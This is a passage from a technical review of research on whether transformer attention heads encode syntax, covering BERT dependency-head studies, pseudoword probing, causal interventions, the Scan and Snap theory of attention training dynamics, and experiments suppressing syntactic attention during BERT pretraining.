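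Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on larger models with 384 heads each. They used the English part of Parallel Universal Dependencies (PUD), a set of 1,000 sentences in many languages with matching grammatical annotations. The best head in BERT-large (uncased) scored 86.4% on direct objects, against a positional baseline of 40.5%, and 60.7% on subjects, against 40.4%. They did not consider which of the two words governs the other, so their scoring is slightly more lenient than that of Clark and colleagues.

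Both studies measured the best head's accuracy on the same sentences they used to choose it. With hundreds of heads to choose from, one could do well by chance. This matters little for common relations. In a BERT-large model with random weights, Htut and colleagues found that the best head identified only 12.9% of direct objects. The risk is greater for rare relations. All the scores for clauses that serve as subjects are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test set had only 27 of them. On these clauses, a model that Htut and colleagues had trained further on a reasoning task scored 63.0%, compared with 48.1% for ordinary BERT, which is a difference of four examples if there were 27.

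In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested multilingual BERT on PUD in 18 languages. PUD is a weaker test of unseen text than the Wall Street Journal because some of its sentences come from Wikipedia, and multilingual BERT learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages. They mentioned this problem but did not measure the overlap.

The other languages partly solve the problem. The original sentences were in English, German, French, Italian or Spanish, and professional translators produced the versions in the remaining languages. Because the Hindi sentences in PUD were translated for the corpus, they are unlikely to appear in Hindi Wikipedia, even if multilingual BERT was trained on the English originals. One head, the ninth in layer 3, linked 52% of Hindi subjects to their verbs, against a positional baseline of 10%, and 60%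 of English subjects, against a baseline of 39%. Hindi verbs usually come at the end of the sentence, often several words after the subject, so a head that relied on English word order would do badly.

### Why no head recovers a whole sentence

A dependency tree gives every word except the root exactly one governor. The usual score for a whole sentence is the percentage of words whose governor a method identifies correctly. Clark and colleagues' best head reached 34.5%, while always choosing the next word to the right gives 26.3%.

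This test can produce links that don't form a tree, such as two words that each govern the other. Htut and colleagues therefore also used an algorithm that finds the tree with the largest total attention weight. Trained models did much better than a model with random weights, but in most cases only slightly better than a baseline tree that links each word to the next. The comparison with this baseline favored the trained models, because the researchers gave the correct root of each sentence to the algorithm but not to the baseline.

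Ravishankar and colleagues used a similar algorithm, but first multiplied the weight from one word to another by the weight in the opposite direction. A link therefore counted as strong only if the two words attended to each other. They describe earlier results on whole trees as only marginally above the baseline. In multilingual BERT, the best head beat a baseline that links neighbouring words by 1 to 13 points, depending on the language, and by about 6 points on average across the 18 languages. The table gives the percentage of correct links for six of them.

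| Language | Baseline | Best head before fine-tuning | Best head after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 40 | 53 | 78 |
| German | 36 | 49 | 76 |
| English | 36 | 47 | 71 |
| Korean | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| French | 40 | 41 | 45 |
| Chinese | 41 | 42 | 38 |

Fine-tuning the model to predict dependency trees raised the score for English from 47% to 71%, so a head can represent most of a tree if training rewards it. But Ravishankar and colleagues scored the model's attention on the same PUD sentences they had fine-tuned it on, after 20 passes through them, so part of the increase could come from memorizing those trees. They tested the resulting parser on other sentences, but not its attention heads. The scores from before fine-tuning don't have this problem, because the model had not yet learned from the annotations.

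A head can do well on a single relation and still do poorly on whole trees. "The curator restored the astrolabe" has four dependencies, and a head that finds only objects gets one of them right. Clark and colleagues found nine different best heads across 14 relations, so the information about one sentence is spread over many heads.

Removing separators probably lowers the score further. In head 8-10, a word such as "the" gives most of its attention to the separator, but the tree algorithms remove separators before they start. They must then link "the" to another word using the small weights that remain, even though the head was probably not linking it to anything.

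If the information is spread over many heads, combining them should help. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the governor of each word from all 144 heads. It gives each candidate *i* for the governor of word *j* the probability

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} \left(w_k a^{k}_{ij} + u_k a^{k}_{ji}\right)\right)$$

Here $a^k_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word *i* to word *j* in head *k*, and the probe learns the numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$, which set how much it relies on each head in each direction. It found the right governor for 61% of words. When the probe could also use ready-made GloVe word vectors to adjust these numbers to the two words involved, so that it could rely on head 8-11 for pairs such as "the" and "cat", it reached 77%. With attention from a BERT model whose weights were mostly random, the same probe reached only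 30%.

BERT's attention heads together therefore contain much more grammatical information than any single head. *Derivational Probing* (2025), a study of BERT's internal vectors, reports that small units such as subject phrases emerge in lower layers, while the links between the main verb and its direct dependents emerge in higher ones. If so, a head in a lower layer would lack some of the information it needs for the whole syntax tree.

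### Grammar or familiar word pairs

The best probe used word vectors as well as BERT's attention. A simple network that used only word vectors and the distances between words reached 58%, so some of what looks like grammar can be predicted from the words themselves. A model trained on text where "restored" often appears near "painting" could link the two in a new sentence without identifying "painting" as the object. It would then be generalizing from word associations rather than recalling a passage or using grammar.

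*Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested whether heads in a GPT model attend more to a noun that suits the verb than to one that doesn't. At least 18 heads gave more attention to the suitable noun in over 70% of cases, whatever its grammatical relation to the verb, and two of them reached 95%. On ordinary text, such a head could score well at finding direct objects simply because objects usually suit their verbs.

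*Open Sesame* (2019) examined BERT's attention when a sentence contains a second noun that could be mistaken for the verb's subject. Its confusion score is 0 if attention goes only to the right noun and 1 if it is spread evenly. The average scores were closer to 1. Confusion was lower when the distracting noun was in a relative clause than when it was in a prepositional phrase, so grammatical structure made a difference. But nouns in relative clauses still added to the confusion, even though they can't be the subject of the main verb.

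For a stricter test, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used what they call Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in an English treebank's test sentences with pseudowords, which look like English but have no meaning. Each pseudoword had the same part of speech and grammatical form as the word it replaced. "The curator restores the astrolabe" might become "The plome snirks the drabe". Words such as "the" stayed, and the dependency tree did not change. These sentences are almost certainly unseen text as well.

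The researchers trained two kinds of probe on 9,444 ordinary sentences and tested them on 1,398 sentences in both ordinary and Jabberwocky versions. The probes used the internal vectors of BERT, GPT-2 or RoBERTa (a model similar to BERT) to predict how many links separate two words in the dependency tree. "Curator" and "astrolabe", for example, are two links apart because both depend on "restores".

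With one kind of probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points on Jabberwocky sentences, but BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that used only word vectors and positions. The other probe's score was the correlation between predicted and true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that used only the most common tree shapes fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 that comes from linking neighbouring words.

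The probes were therefore relying partly on the meanings of words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make no claim about how much the models themselves rely on meaning, because they trained the probes only on ordinary sentences and the probes may have learned to use cues that pseudowords lack. Tokenization could also have contributed. When a model split a word into pieces, the researchers used only the first piece's vector. Models probably split pseudowords more often than ordinary words, and the grammatical ending, such as the "s" in "snirks", may then be in a later piece.

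Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested probes on internal vectors, not attention heads, and nobody seems to have repeated Clark and colleagues' test of individual heads on pseudoword sentences. Replacing words one for one would leave the positional baseline at 40%. Head 8-10's accuracy on direct objects should stay far above that if it relies on grammar, but fall towards it if it relies on familiar word pairs.

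*Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022), which extracts dependency structure from attention weights, may be the closest approach. It starts from the idea that words of the same class can replace each other in a grammatical relation without making the sentence ungrammatical, as "door" could replace "astrolabe". A link that remains strong through many such replacements can't depend on one familiar pair of words. However, replacing one familiar word with another is a milder test than replacing most of a sentence with pseudowords.

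Studies of models' outputs, rather than their attention, suggest that models use both grammar and meaning. *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (Lasri, Seminck and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT with people on whether a verb should be singular or plural. Both made more mistakes when the sentence was nonsensical, and the effect was larger for BERT. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared natural grammars, which group words into phrases, with artificial ones based on word position. Models judged sentences better under the natural grammars. With pseudowords, the difference was much smaller but still present in every model.

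### What happens when researchers alter the model

An accuracy of 87% shows that a head's attention matches a grammatical relation, but not that BERT's predictions depend on the head. Most later research has the same limitation. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on what transformer language models know about syntax. Of the 140 that examined internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. But 81% of the research was purely observational, meaning it measured models without altering them. The reviewers relied on each article's own assessment of its evidence, and they note that positive results are more likely to be published. They also observe that models often handle agreement and similar phenomena worse when the words are rare or invented.

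*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), an early causal test, changed the number of the subject, such as from "curator" to "curators", and measured each attention head's contribution to the resulting change in the verb. For most sentence structures, the contributions added up to nearly zero, and the study concludes that they may be noise. This is weak evidence against syntactic heads, because a head that links verbs to subjects should attend to "curator" and "curators" in much the same way, so the change may hardly affect its attention weights.

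In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied individual units, the single numbers that make up a model's internal vectors. Using pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for 67 phenomena in English, they selected the 1% of units that responded most differently to the two. Switching these units off in seven language models lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Google's Gemma 3. When they switched off 5% of units instead, accuracy fell by 15.2 points for the selected units and 12.7 for random ones, a much smaller difference.

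These ablations are causal evidence about units in the residual stream, not about attention heads. In a separate analysis without ablation, Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked at the output of attention and of feed-forward layers individually. For agreement, such as between subject and verb, most of the responsive units were in feed-forward layers. Attention units were more common for phenomena that often connect distant words:

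- the use of words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative or a question earlier in the sentence;
- the link between a word such as "herself" and the person it refers to;
- questions and relative clauses in which a phrase has moved, as in "what the curator restored".

Agreement still depends on attention, because a feed-forward layer can match a verb to its subject only if attention has already brought information about the subject to the verb's position. The attention units don't correspond to single heads, because the researchers recorded them after the model had combined the output of all heads in a layer.

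The same caution applies to *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), which does provide causal evidence about attention heads. The study switched off individual heads and feed-forward blocks while models changed the syntactic form of sentences, and measured the effect on next-token probabilities. Attention accounted for 35% of the total effect and feed-forward blocks for 65%.

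The most direct causal evidence about single heads comes from *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), a study of translation in three multilingual language models. It used interchange interventions, which copy internal states from one prompt into another. In one example, the first prompt contains a partial French translation of "I saw the green car" that stops just before the noun, "voiture", since this adjective follows the noun in French. The second contains a partial Dutch translation of "I saw the red chair" that stops before the adjective, "rode". When the researchers copied the internal state of layer 14 of Llama 3 8B from the Dutch prompt into the French one, the most likely next word became "verte", French for "green". The model was still translating the first sentence into French, but had switched to Dutch word order.

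They then copied the output of one head at a time in the layer that had caused the switch in each model. Head 25 of layer 14 stood out in Llama 3, and head 0 of layer 15 stood out in Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. Copying one of these heads made words that fit the other word order up to about three to five times as likely as copying an average head in the same layer did. In mGPT, a smaller model, the effect was weaker and shared by several heads.

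To check that these heads encode word order rather than the choice of language, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average for another target language. The predictions generally shifted more when that language had a different word order. The shifts were small and did not appear in Llama 3 or Aya Expanse when the original target language was German.

These results show that a single head can influence word order. But the study measured how the heads affect the next word, not which words they attend to, so it is unknown whether they link adjectives to nouns the way head 8-10 in BERT links objects to verbs.

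## 2023: How training leads attention away from common tokens

Measurements of trained models show that some heads favour rare tokens and others link grammatically related words, but they don't explain why training produces these heads. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial explanation by proving that training a simplified transformer moves attention towards tokens that occur with one particular next token, and away from tokens that occur with many. Researchers later drew on this theory in the debate over memorization, because it derives a preference for distinctive words from ordinary next-token prediction. But the theorems concern how well a token distinguishes one continuation from another, and a token can do that without being rare.

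### The simplified model

The model has a single attention head and an output layer, which turns the head's output into a score for each possible next token. The last token of a passage is the query, and the tokens before it are the context. The query attends to the context but not to itself.

Real transformers compute attention scores from token vectors. Tian and colleagues instead give every pair of a query token *m* and a context token *l* its own adjustable score, $z_{ml}$. A second table has a score for every pair of a context token and a next token. All scores start at zero, so the head initially attends equally to every position. The proofs also rely on several assumptions:

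- The model has no positional encoding, the component that tells a transformer where each token stands, so the order of the context makes no difference.
- Passages are so long that each token's share of the context equals its probability.
- The output layer learns much faster than the attention scores.
- Each next token always follows the same query token, although one query token can precede many next tokens.
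- All next tokens are equally frequent in training, and their contexts overlap only weakly.
- The vocabulary is much larger than the square of the number of possible next tokens.

The main analysis also leaves out the residual connection, which would pass the query's own vector to the output layer.

Let $P(l \mid n)$ be the probability that a context position contains token *l* when the next token is *n*. A token is *distinct* if this probability is above zero for exactly one next token, and *common* if it is above zero for several. Tian and colleagues give "the", "this" and "which" as examples of common tokens. These definitions do not depend on how often a token occurs in the whole corpus.

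### Why the scores move apart

When the next token is *n*, the total attention that context token *l* receives is

$$c_{nl} = \frac{P(l \mid n)\, e^{z_{ml}}}{\sum_{l'} P(l' \mid n)\, e^{z_{ml'}}}$$

The model then divides this list of numbers by its Euclidean length, so that the squares add up to 1. This gives a vector $f_n$ for each next token. The dot product of two such vectors measures how much the contexts of the two next tokens overlap, and only common tokens contribute to it.

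The output layer learns first. After each passage, gradient descent raises the scores that link the context tokens to the correct next token and lowers the scores that link them to other possible next tokens. A distinct token therefore becomes evidence for its next token. Some passages raise a common token's scores and others lower them, so it ends up as weak evidence or none.

This gives the attention scores something to learn from. Because the head's output has a fixed length, more attention to one token leaves less room for the rest. Raising a token's score helps only if that token supports the correct answer better than the current mixture does. For a distinct token, the rate of change is

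$$\dot z_{ml} = \eta_Z\, f_{nl}^2\, \xi_n$$

and for a common token it is

$$\dot z_{ml} = -\eta_Z \sum_n \left(1 - f_{nl}^2\right) \xi_n$$

Here $\eta_Z$ is the learning rate of the attention scores, and the sum covers the tokens that can follow the query. The quantity $\xi_n$ combines the remaining prediction error with the overlap between contexts. Tian and colleagues prove that $\xi_n$ is always positive, so attention shifts from the common token to distinct tokens.

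The result for common tokens is narrower than the one for distinct tokens. The formula above applies when the vocabulary contains only one common token. For several common tokens, the paper proves a decline in attention only in a symmetrical case, in which each common token is equally frequent in every context and the distinct tokens of each next token have matching frequencies. Under the general formula, a token that is frequent before one next token and very infrequent before another can gain attention, even though it is common by definition.

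### An example with three context words

Suppose the query is "the" and the next word is either "astrolabe" or "fresco". The context consists of "museum" and "brass" in a ratio of four to three when the next word is "astrolabe", and of "museum" and "plaster" in the same ratio when it is "fresco". "Museum" is a common token, while "brass" and "plaster" are distinct tokens. These contexts overlap more than the theorems allow, but the gradient is easy to calculate exactly with only two possible next words. Each update uses one passage of each kind, with a learning rate of 5 for the output layer and 1 for attention.

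At first, "museum" receives 4/7 of the attention in an "astrolabe" passage and "brass" receives 3/7. The model then scales these two weights to a vector of length 1, giving 0.8 and 0.6. The two possible next words each have a probability of 0.5, so the error is 0.5.

The output layer changes first. The score linking "brass" to "astrolabe" rises by 5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5, and the score linking "brass" to "fresco" falls by 1.5. One passage raises the score linking "museum" to "astrolabe" by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, so it stays at zero.

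"Astrolabe" now leads "fresco" by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so its probability is 0.858 and the error is 0.142. The attention score of "brass" rises by the error times the lead times the square of the share "museum" has, or 0.142 × 1.8 × 0.64 = 0.163. If "museum" had no share, the score of "brass" would not rise. The score of "museum" falls by 0.163 in each kind of passage, or 0.327 in total after rounding.

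The table follows an "astrolabe" passage through two rounds, each with an update to the output layer and then one to attention.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score of "museum" | 0 | −0.327 | −0.451 |
| Attention score of "brass" | 0 | 0.163 | 0.225 |
| Share of attention to "museum" | 57% | 45% | 40% |
| Share of attention to "brass" | 43% | 55% | 60% |
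| Probability of "astrolabe" | 50% | 91% | 95% |

After one round, "brass" receives more attention than "museum", although "museum" is more frequent in the passage. The second round raises the score of "brass" by only 0.062. By then, the error has fallen to 0.054 and the squared share of "museum" to 0.40.

In this theory, the scores belong to pairs of words rather than passages, so a preference carries over to unseen text only for pairs that occurred in training. If "the" follows "brass" and "museum" in a sentence that wasn't in the training data, the head will still attend more to "brass" than to "museum". A pair that never occurred in training keeps its score of zero.

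### Which distinct tokens gain most

A distinct token's growth depends on the square of its share, $f_{nl}^2$. Suppose the context of "astrolabe" also includes "rete", the name of one of the instrument's parts, and "brass" appears there three times as often. Both words are distinct, but the score of "brass" initially grows nine times as fast.

Tian and colleagues derive an exact formula for this advantage. Let $r$ be the squared ratio of the two tokens' attention, minus 1. If the more frequent token's score starts at zero, then

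$$r(t) = r(0)\, e^{2 z_{ml}(t)}$$

In the example, $r$ starts at 9 − 1 = 8 and reaches 21.7 once the score of "brass" has risen by 0.5. By then, the score of "rete" has risen by only about 0.04, and "brass" receives almost 4.8 times as much attention as "rete", up from three times. Among distinct tokens, attention therefore decreases first for those that occur least often with the query and the next token.

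If two distinct tokens are about equally frequent, a small difference in their starting scores can decide which one receives more attention. Real models start from random values, and Tian and colleagues suggest that having several heads may help because each could settle on a different combination of tokens.

### Why one token does not take everything

Both parts of $\xi_n$ shrink during training. The prediction error falls as the output layer improves, and the overlap between contexts falls as the common token loses attention. These changes therefore reduce $\xi_n$, the term that drives them.

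Using several approximations, Tian and colleagues estimate that, with one query and one common token, the change comes after roughly $K \ln M / \eta_Y$ to $2K \ln M / \eta_Y$ updates, where *K* is the number of possible next tokens, *M* is the vocabulary size and $\eta_Y$ is the output learning rate. The growth factor $e^{2z}$ of the leading token can rise at most in proportion to the number of updates before the change, and only with the logarithm of that number afterwards.

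For example, with 10 next tokens, 1,000 vocabulary tokens and an output learning rate of 0.5, the slowdown begins after about 140 to 280 updates. By Tian and colleagues' formula, continuing from 1,000 updates to a million would multiply the growth factor by at most 1.6. Attention keeps changing, but so slowly that several distinct tokens keep part of the weight. They call this "snapping". It happens earlier and leaves attention more spread out when the output layer learns faster, whereas faster attention learning makes attention more concentrated.

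### Distinct tokens are not always rare

A distinct token appears before only one next token, which limits how frequent it can be. Suppose there are ten equally frequent next tokens. A distinct token that fills 40% of the context before one of them makes up 4% of all context tokens, while a common token that fills 40% of every context makes up 40%. So if a distinct token and a common token are equally frequent in the contexts where they occur, the distinct one is rarer overall.

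A rare token can also lose attention. A token that makes up 1% of the context before each of two next tokens, and never appears before the other eight, makes up only 0.2% of all context tokens. It is 20 times rarer than the distinct token at 4%, but it is common by definition. If it is the only common token, then by the theorem it loses attention.

The paper's result about frequency is that, among the distinct tokens of one next token, the one that occurs most often in that context gains the most attention. The paper proves nothing about a token's total count in a corpus. Its result favours "brass" over "rete", whereas a head that attends to the rarest token in a sentence, as the translation models' rare-word head often did, would attend to "rete".

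In natural text, very few words are strictly distinct, because a language model predicts a token at every position. A word at the start of an article is therefore part of the context for hundreds of different next tokens. For models with a residual connection, Tian and colleagues describe a looser definition that compares only passages ending in the same query token. Rare words will often be distinct in this sense because few passages contain them. For example, if only one training passage contains "rete" and a later "the", only one next token can follow.

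Such a link may be an accident of that passage. Tian and colleagues note that a larger dataset would suppress tokens that look distinct in a small one but are actually common. But until the model has seen more data, the same gradient would raise attention to those tokens, which could help it reproduce a passage it sees many times in training. The theory shows that a preference for distinctive words can arise without recall, but it does not rule out that the preference plays a part in recall.

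The theorems also assume that all next tokens are equally frequent, but in real corpora rare words contribute to learning less often than common ones. *TIDE* (2026) estimates from word frequencies in WikiText-103 that the input vectors of a group of rare tokens get about a millionth as much training signal as those of a group of common ones. That estimate doesn't cover attention, but a separate attention score for a pair such as "the" and "rete" would have a similar problem, because it would change only when both words occur in the same passage.

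In a real transformer, words share parameters, which could solve this problem. Choi and colleagues found that a linear formula can recover a word's rarity from BERT's input vectors. A head could therefore learn from many moderately rare, informative words to favour rarity in general, and apply that preference to words that barely appeared in training. This would explain a rare-word head better than separate scores do, but Tian and colleagues' proofs don't cover shared parameters.

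### Tests on synthetic data and Wikipedia

Tian and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial sequences with two possible next tokens and a vocabulary of 30. Ten tokens occurred before both next tokens, and each next token also had ten distinct tokens that occurred only before it, with probabilities that increased steadily from the first to the tenth. As predicted, attention concentrated on the most frequent distinct tokens. When they set the output layer's learning rate to ten times that of attention, training converged faster and attention was more spread out.

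These tests used stochastic gradient descent, the method that the theory describes. With Adam, which adapts the size of each parameter's updates, different learning rates led the head to focus on different subsets of the distinct tokens. This weakens the prediction about frequency for current language models, which developers usually train with Adam or a similar method. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) gives other evidence that the choice of method matters for rare words. It finds that plain gradient descent works poorly with large vocabularies when a few words are very frequent and most are rare. It studies a simple model without attention and uses sign descent in place of Adam.

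The researchers trained one-layer and three-layer transformers on real text from WikiText-2. Attention in the lowest layer became concentrated and then almost stopped changing, even though the learning rate stayed the same. They also trained one-layer models on WikiText-2 and the larger WikiText-103, and measured the entropy of attention on the held-out validation sets. Entropy is lower when attention is concentrated on fewer tokens. Higher learning rates led to lower entropy, as the theory predicts.

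The held-out test therefore shows how concentrated attention was, but not which tokens received it. A head that always attended to full stops would also have low entropy. Tian and colleagues don't report whether the favoured tokens in WikiText were distinct, were rare, or occurred often with the query, so the evidence for those preferences comes only from the synthetic data.

### Extensions to more realistic models

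Later in 2023, a largely overlapping team removed some of the restrictions. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *JoMA*, added residual connections and a nonlinear feed-forward layer, and replaced the two categories of token with a continuous measure:

$$\Delta_{lm} = \text{discriminative value of } l \times P(l \mid m)$$

The discriminative value is the average training signal when token *l* appears with query *m*, and $P(l \mid m)$ is how often it does so. Suppose one token has a value of 1 but fills 1% of the context, while another has a value of 0.3 and fills 20%. Multiplying value by frequency gives 0.01 and 0.06, so attention to the second token grows faster. Rarity is therefore a disadvantage unless a token's discriminative value is high enough to compensate.

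With a linear feed-forward layer, the token with the largest product eventually dominates. With a nonlinear one, attention first narrows to tokens that often occur with the query, then widens later in training to include tokens that occur with it less often. One-layer models trained on WikiText showed this pattern, but it was less clear in the larger pre-trained models OPT-2.7B and Pythia. As before, the tests on real text measured how concentrated attention was, not how frequent the attended tokens were. The paper's explanation of how several layers interact is qualitative, not a full proof.

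Later work supports the assumption that the output layer learns first. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to decide whether a sequence contains a particular symbol. They prove that updating attention once and then fully training the output layer fails for at least one choice of symbol. Training succeeds if they update the output layer once, then attention once, and then finish training the output layer. When they trained both layers together, the output layer also separated the target symbol from the others before attention did.

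All symbols in their task are equally frequent, but attention still learns to favour the target symbol, so a token doesn't need to be rare for a head to single it out. Li, Huang and colleagues reach a related result for a single attention layer in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*. In their analysis, attention selects the context tokens with the highest priority for the last token and then mixes them.

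Neither of these results explains how attention learns to use word order. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied this with artificial sequences in which each token depended on the previous 12 positions. They divided these positions into three groups of unequal importance and trained a one-layer model with three heads. All the heads first attended to the most important group. One head then moved to the second group, and eventually each head attended to a different group.

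With only 600 training sequences, the model began to fit random noise, but its attention stayed on the two most important groups. The noise affected the matrices that process the information attention selects. This is a small-scale example of a model fitting the peculiarities of its training data while its attention follows a general pattern, though it concerns positions rather than word frequency.

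The theory that Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) present in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* comes closest to real language models. They criticise earlier theories, including *Scan and Snap*, for leaving out positional encoding and residual connections. Their theory includes both and covers several attention layers trained on natural text, but it omits feed-forward layers. It describes the weights early in training with formulas based on how often words follow one another and how often they occur in the same context.

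These formulas put rare tokens at a disadvantage because they depend on word frequency. One component measures whether two words tend to follow the same words, as "car" and "truck" do, and multiplies this similarity by the frequency of both words. Other things being equal, frequent words therefore form stronger associations at the start of training.

Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. At the lower of their two learning rates, the theorem guarantees a close match between predicted and actual weights for only about five updates. In practice, the match lasted much longer. Even at a learning rate ten times as high, the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and still above 0.7 after 100.

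They also compared the formulas with Pythia-1.4B, using word statistics from OpenWebText. Early in training, the predicted attention associations closely matched the model's in every layer except the first. The first layer is where Voita and colleagues found the rare-word head in translation models, and where two GPT-2 heads favour rarer tokens.

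## 2023: When syntactic attention appears during training, and what happens without it

The studies of fully trained BERT models did not show whether BERT needs its syntactic heads to learn grammar. Angelica Chen and colleagues tested this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by measuring the heads throughout training and penalising BERT for developing them. The heads appeared abruptly and early, just before a sharp improvement in grammar, and BERT learned less grammar without them.

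Naomi Saphra, one of the researchers, explains in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) why they did not just switch off heads in a trained model. A component may interact with so much of the network that removing it causes damage unrelated to its function. She argues that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should emerge together during training.

### Measuring syntactic attention

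Chen and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch three times, with different random starting values, on BookCorpus and a 2020 copy of English Wikipedia. They use the term *syntactic attention structure* for the tendency of individual attention heads to specialise in particular dependency relations.

Their measure extends Clark and colleagues' method of scoring single heads, but counts attention in either direction. For word *i*, head *h* picks the word with the strongest link:

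$$f_h(i) = \arg\max_j \, \max\left(a^h_{ij},\, a^h_{ji}\right)$$

For each relation *R*, they keep the head that picks the correct governor most often. The score for the whole model, called the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), is the share of all links that these best heads get right:

$$\text{UAS} = \frac{\sum_R \max_h \left|\{(i,j) \in R : f_h(i) = j\}\right|}{\sum_R |R|}$$

Suppose a test set has 100 determiners, 40 subjects and 60 objects, and the best heads for these relations find 90, 20 and 45 of the governors, respectively. The score is 155 out of 200, or 77.5%.

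This is easier than recovering a sentence's whole dependency tree, because the correct relation label determines which head to consult for each word. A high score shows that the model has suitable heads, not that it could parse the sentence by itself. The test used 1,000 documents from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank.

### Two jumps early in training

The researchers measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and a slightly different unacceptable one, such as "The curator restores the astrolabe" and "The curator restore the astrolabe". To score a sentence, they hid one token at a time and added up the log probabilities BERT gave to the hidden tokens. BERT is correct on a pair if the acceptable sentence scores higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

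In all three runs, BERT's loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The syntactic score jumped at the beginning of this drop and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began its own sharp rise shortly afterwards. Chen and colleagues dated each jump to the point where the curve *f* bends upwards most:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \left\{[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]\right\}$$

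For example, if a score is 10 at step 15,000, 12 at step 20,000 and 40 at step 25,000, the bend at step 20,000 is 28 − 2 = 26.

These jumps remained when the researchers measured the attention weight itself and the relative probability of the two sentences, instead of using all-or-nothing scores. All-or-nothing scoring can make a gradual change look sudden, because a head scores zero until its weight on the right word exceeds every other weight. Five public BERT training runs had a similar early rise in both scores, but their checkpoints were too far apart to show which rose first. The researchers say a different architecture or other training settings might make the change gradual.

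Between the two jumps, BERT's internal vectors became more complex by several measures, including an estimate of how many independent directions they vary in. They had been getting simpler for most of training up to then. The paper calls this interval a "memorization phase", a term from a theory in which networks first absorb information and then compress it. Despite the name, none of the measures tests whether BERT can reproduce a training sentence, so they are not evidence of recall.

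### Training BERT without syntactic attention

To change how much syntactic attention BERT developed, Chen and colleagues added a term to its training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \left(\max_h a^h_{ij} + \max_h a^h_{ji}\right)$$

Here *D(i)* is the set of words that word *i* governs, according to an automatic parser. Each maximum is taken over all heads in all layers. A positive λ penalises attention between grammatical partners, and a negative λ rewards it. Suppose the largest attention weight from "restored" to "astrolabe" in any head is 0.8 and the largest in the opposite direction is 0.5. With λ at 0.001, the value used for suppression, this pair adds 0.0013 to the loss.

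The table gives averages over three runs for each kind of training. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the researchers trained each model further on each task before testing it on that task.

| Syntactic attention | Steps | Prediction loss | BLiMP (%) | GLUE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100,000 | 1.77 | 74 | 74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 100,000 | 2.02 | 67 | 69 |
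| Promoted throughout | 100,000 | 2.39 | 74 | 59 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 100,000 | 1.75 | 75 | 74 |
| Ordinary training | 300,000 | 1.55 | 75 | 74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 300,000 | 1.76 | 62 | 73 |
| Promoted throughout | 300,000 | 2.17 | 77 | 63 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 300,000 | 1.55 | 76 | 75 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared. By step 300,000, BLiMP accuracy was 13 points lower than in ordinary training, about half of BERT's usual advantage over guessing. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because both averages have a standard error of five points. The paper's conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong for BLiMP as a whole, because the suppressed models still scored above chance and, as the researchers note, BERT eventually found other ways to represent some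 of the grammar.

Promoting syntactic attention had little effect on BLiMP but made prediction and language understanding much worse. BERT therefore seems to need some syntactic attention but to gain little from having more than it develops naturally.

### Brief suppression and a competing strategy

The suppressed models' loss dropped suddenly at about step 6,000, well before the sudden drop in ordinary training. For a short time, these models predicted text better than ordinary BERT. Chen and colleagues infer that another useful way to predict hidden words competes with syntactic attention early in training.

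If so, a short period of suppression should help, because BERT could begin to learn the other strategy and then add syntactic attention. The researchers tested this by removing the penalty after different numbers of steps, and 3,000 worked best. Syntactic attention then appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, and the loss at step 100,000 was slightly lower. By step 300,000 the advantage was no longer statistically significant, so brief suppression sped up training without clearly improving the final model.

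Models did worst when the penalty ended during the drop at step 6,000. When it ended later, the syntactic score never made its usual jump.

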